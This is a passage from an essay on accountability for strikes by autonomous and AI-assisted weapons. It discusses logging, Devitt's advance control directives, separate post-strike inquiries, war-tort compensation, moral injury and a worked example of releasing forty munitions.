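Filler distinguishes traceability, the technical ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which belongs to a person. Logs can make it much harder for that person to give a false account of what happened, and Filler expects software records to be better than the memories of frightened people.

The record has to show what was on her screen, how old the video was, what she asked, and how long she had. Without these, even a complete log of the software's calculations would be useless for judging her. The record should also include refusals. Good records would have helped an honest army whether the intelligence officers' account of Israel's Lavender system is true or the army's is. The Cove points out that if the officers' account is true, the procedure for approving targets was inadequate, and if the army's account is true, the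 procedure was adequate but the army cannot demonstrate this to an independent reviewer.

Records tend to implicate the people whose work is easiest to record. A camera can capture an officer's screen every second, while the only record of the meeting that accepted the weapon's error rate may be two lines of minutes. An investigator who has only the screen recordings will find the officer's mistakes. The army should therefore keep test reports and procurement decisions for as long as it keeps those recordings.

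Logging also changes what people do. Devitt warns against consent becoming a box-ticking ritual, and an officer who knows that reviewers will look for a tick beside "alternatives considered" will provide one. An explanation in her own words is harder to fake, though slower to write. The best protection against concealment is to automatically send a copy of the log to an inspector outside the unit who has clearance to read it. Units that investigated themselves produced many of the weak casualty assessments that Hathaway and Khan describe. Schipper's interviews also gave him reason to think that accountability erodes in the review after a weapon's use.

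### Writing the decision down in advance

Devitt combines several of these ideas in what she calls an advance control directive. It is meant for weapons that act too fast for a person to follow, too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or while out of contact. She borrows the idea from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have written advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to speak for themselves.

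A commander would prepare her directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in simulation. They would run the mission on a computer, slowing a fast weapon down or speeding a slow one up until people could follow each step, and then decide what it may and may not do. Devitt suggests nine headings for the document:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
- the terrain, weather and other conditions it needs
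- the missions it may carry out
- the legal rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does
- safety procedures
- what to do about damaged machines
- what the machine must record.

Once launched, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive, and it sends its records when contact resumes. More senior commanders must understand the directives of the units below them and accept ultimate responsibility.

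Devitt holds a commander morally responsible only if she decides freely, knows the circumstances and is capable of the task. A commander whose staff gave her only selected facts to get her signature would not meet these conditions. She would not be culpable, but the relatives would still have reason to question her, and in answering she would name the people who misled her.

Devitt acknowledges a weakness in the medical model, citing extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions and won't change their minds. This addresses changes in the machine but not in its surroundings, so a munition may behave exactly as it did in the simulation and still hit a clinic that has opened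 since the simulation.

The comparison also fails because of who bears the risk. A patient signs for what will happen to her own body. Devitt answers the objection that a commander takes no such risk by saying that commanders risk legal trouble and moral injury. The larger problem is that the people in the clinic take most of the risk and never sign anything. None of the nine headings covers them, so a tenth should state which civilian places might resemble the target, who looked for them, and who will speak to the survivors if the weapon hits one.

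With that addition, a directive is probably the most useful document an army could require. It protects a commander from becoming a scapegoat because it shows what headquarters told her. But it could also grow into 200 pages that lawyers write and she signs without reading. Senior officers could guard against that by asking her to explain it aloud, without notes, before the launch. Filler similarly argues that a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate killing to it.

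### Five processes after a wrong strike

After the munition hits the clinic, the public needs to know whether anybody committed a crime, and the army has to decide whether the commander should keep her post. Other units need to know why the weapon selected the clinic as a target. The relatives need an explanation and money, and the commander may need medical care.

| Process | Does it depend on fault? | What it cannot do without |
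|---|---|---|
| Criminal inquiry | Yes | A suspect's right to stay silent |
| Decision on her command | Sometimes | Speed, and a judge who did not approve the strike |
| Safety investigation | No | Witnesses who can admit mistakes without punishment |
| Explanation and compensation | No | Disclosure to people outside the army |
| Care for the commander | No | Confidentiality |

The entries in the last column conflict. If the commander tells safety investigators that she was exhausted and hurried the last check, they can change the shifts. If a prosecutor can use the same statement, her lawyer will advise her not to make it, and the next commander will work the same shifts. Patients would soon stop seeing a therapist who reported to either the investigators or the prosecutor. A criminal inquiry can close before the relatives know what happened, as the German one did after Kunduz.

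After a crash in American military aviation, one board collects confidential statements to prevent the next accident, and a separate investigation gathers evidence that the authorities can publish or use against people. Wrong strikes could be investigated in a similar way. Each inquiry would receive the logs, video and launch settings, but would not share its interviews with the others. An army might put everything embarrassing into the confidential file, so the privilege should cover only what witnesses say. Safety investigators who find evidence of a deliberate killing should have to tell an independent prosecutor that there is evidence to look for.

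Removing a commander is the hardest of the five measures to separate from blame. Filler gives two defences of the navy's rule about sleeping captains. The first is that command is inseparable from responsibility, which implies no fault. The second is that the navy removes leaders who fail to build organisations that can act responsibly without them, and such a leader is at fault. If a commander lost her post after every wrong strike, units would have a strong motive to report civilians as fighters. A better rule would suspend her authority to launch that type of weapon, automatically and for everyone in the same position, until investigators understood the error. The suspension would then carry no accusation, provided it actually ended.

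### Paying for lawful harm

Existing law is weakest on the relatives' claim on the state. If nobody broke a rule, no one owes them anything, and they depend on voluntary payments like the ones Germany made after Kunduz. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which a court orders compensation, and some torts don't require fault. In a 2016 article, she argued that states should be liable when autonomous weapons cause serious violations of the law of war that no person intended. "War Torts" (2022) extends the proposal to all weapons and to civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts.

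This fits both the clinic and the cellar. Relatives would not have to prove what an officer believed, and the state could pay without calling her a criminal. Crootof also expects the bill to encourage armies to take more care, but that depends on its size. At Germany's rate of $5,000 a person, nine deaths cost $45,000. If every error by the 40 munitions killed nine people, the expected bill for a release would be 0.8 × $45,000, or $36,000. That is $900 per munition, which is too little to make any army redesign a sensor. Payments would have to be many times higher to affect an army's behaviour, and this makes states less likely to agree to them. A state facing large bills would also have a reason not to count the dead, so somebody other than the army would have to receive the claims.

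Even small payments can acknowledge a loss, but money that arrives without an explanation may feel like a price for the loss. Some evidence comes from hospitals. Allen Kachalia and his colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims fell by about a third after the University of Michigan's hospitals began to disclose errors, explain them and offer compensation. The study had no comparison group, and the hospitals offered money only when they were at fault. An apology on its own seems to have little effect. Laws that merely stop courts from using a doctor's apology against her did not reduce lawsuits in a 2019 study by Benjamin McMichael and his colleagues.

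If a panel decides a commander's future partly on how she behaves towards the relatives, she will rehearse her remorse, and a reserved officer will do worse than a fluent one. The panel should instead judge whether she answered the relatives' questions truthfully and fully. The relatives can decide for themselves whether to believe she is sorry, and they should be free not to meet her.

Care for the commander should begin regardless of what the inquiries find. Devitt holds that the state must protect decision-makers from moral injury, and that the risk is much lower if the war is just and commanders can act freely and lawfully. The clinical research is less reassuring, since most of the killings that trouble veterans in treatment broke no rule. The commander in the cellar strike would meet all of Devitt's conditions and could still suffer moral injury.

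### Should the system make her feel responsible?

An army could arrange all this for an officer who feels nothing, which Filler would regard as a failure. He most fears that AI will become "moral insulation" or a "moral car wash", with layers of scores and validation that let leaders experience a killing as something the system certified. He thinks guilt and hesitation restrain violence and show that a person takes responsibility seriously. He even treats moral injury as partly a sign that people still take violence as seriously as they should.

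People cheat more when they can do it through a machine, and a commander who feels responsible for the deaths an attack will cause has a motive to ask for another check. Designers could encourage that feeling with a screen that displays how many people she is about to kill, requires her to type her reasons, and shows her the footage afterwards.

But nobody has shown that officers who feel more responsible make better decisions. In the shock experiments, people's feelings did not reliably predict what they did. Guilt can also make decisions worse, for example by stopping a commander from using a weapon that would kill one civilian when her alternative is artillery that would kill three. Filler himself condemns that kind of abstention, so he can't want commanders to hesitate in every case. Deliberately adding to officers' distress would again burden mainly the conscientious ones. His claim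 about moral injury is the least convincing. Moral injury often comes years after the deaths, when it can no longer restrain anyone, and an army doesn't need its officers to fall ill to learn that it should check cellars, because it can learn that from an investigation.

Designers would do better to focus on what the officer understands. She should know what she is deciding, how uncertain the figures are, and that she will have to explain her decision. Any sense of responsibility can follow from that. Designers can compare designs by running exercises with planted errors. A message that nobody has looked at the cellar since 14:10 might well help officers stop more bad strikes without stopping more justified ones. Showing a photograph of a child before every launch might make officers say they feel more responsible but change nothing else, in which case the army should leave it out.

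### The forty munitions

The commander who wants to release 40 munitions is more likely than not to hit something civilian. Headquarters might ask her to approve each attack, which would take an hour at ninety seconds apiece (40 × 90 = 3,600 seconds). If the munitions all find targets within ten minutes, she has fifteen seconds for each. Six officers sharing the work could spend ninety seconds on each. If headquarters cannot provide them, it shouldn't claim that a person approves each target, and any review should examine her decision to release the munitions.

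Most of the work therefore comes beforehand. Whoever accepted the 2 per cent error rate signs for it and states where the testers measured it. Somebody maps the places in the district that have radios, finds the clinic, and excludes it from the search area. The commander releases ten munitions first, in case they share a flaw, and sets all of them to shut down when her survey of civilians goes out of date. If headquarters refuses the map or the time, she can decline to launch. The log then records her reasons and what the army did instead, because a refusal that leads to a heavier bombardment also needs to be explained.

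Suppose the commander does all of this, and one munition drifts outside its area and hits a clinic in the next village. The inspector has the logs that evening. The commander's authority to launch lapses, as any commander's would after a munition strayed, and she gets an appointment with a doctor who reports to nobody. Safety investigators look for the cause. A prosecutor checks whether anyone knew that these munitions stray, and publishes the answer. The state pays the relatives without waiting for either inquiry. The commander tells the relatives, in person or through someone who can reach them, that she thought an error was more likely than not, what she did to keep it away from places like theirs, and why she went ahead.

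The army would still learn too little if it reviewed only launches that went wrong, especially when releases are small. A careless release of five munitions has about a 90 per cent chance of harming no civilians or civilian property (0.98^5 ≈ 0.904). An inspector who reviewed the files of a few randomly chosen launches each month, whatever they had hit, would find some of that carelessness before it killed anyone.
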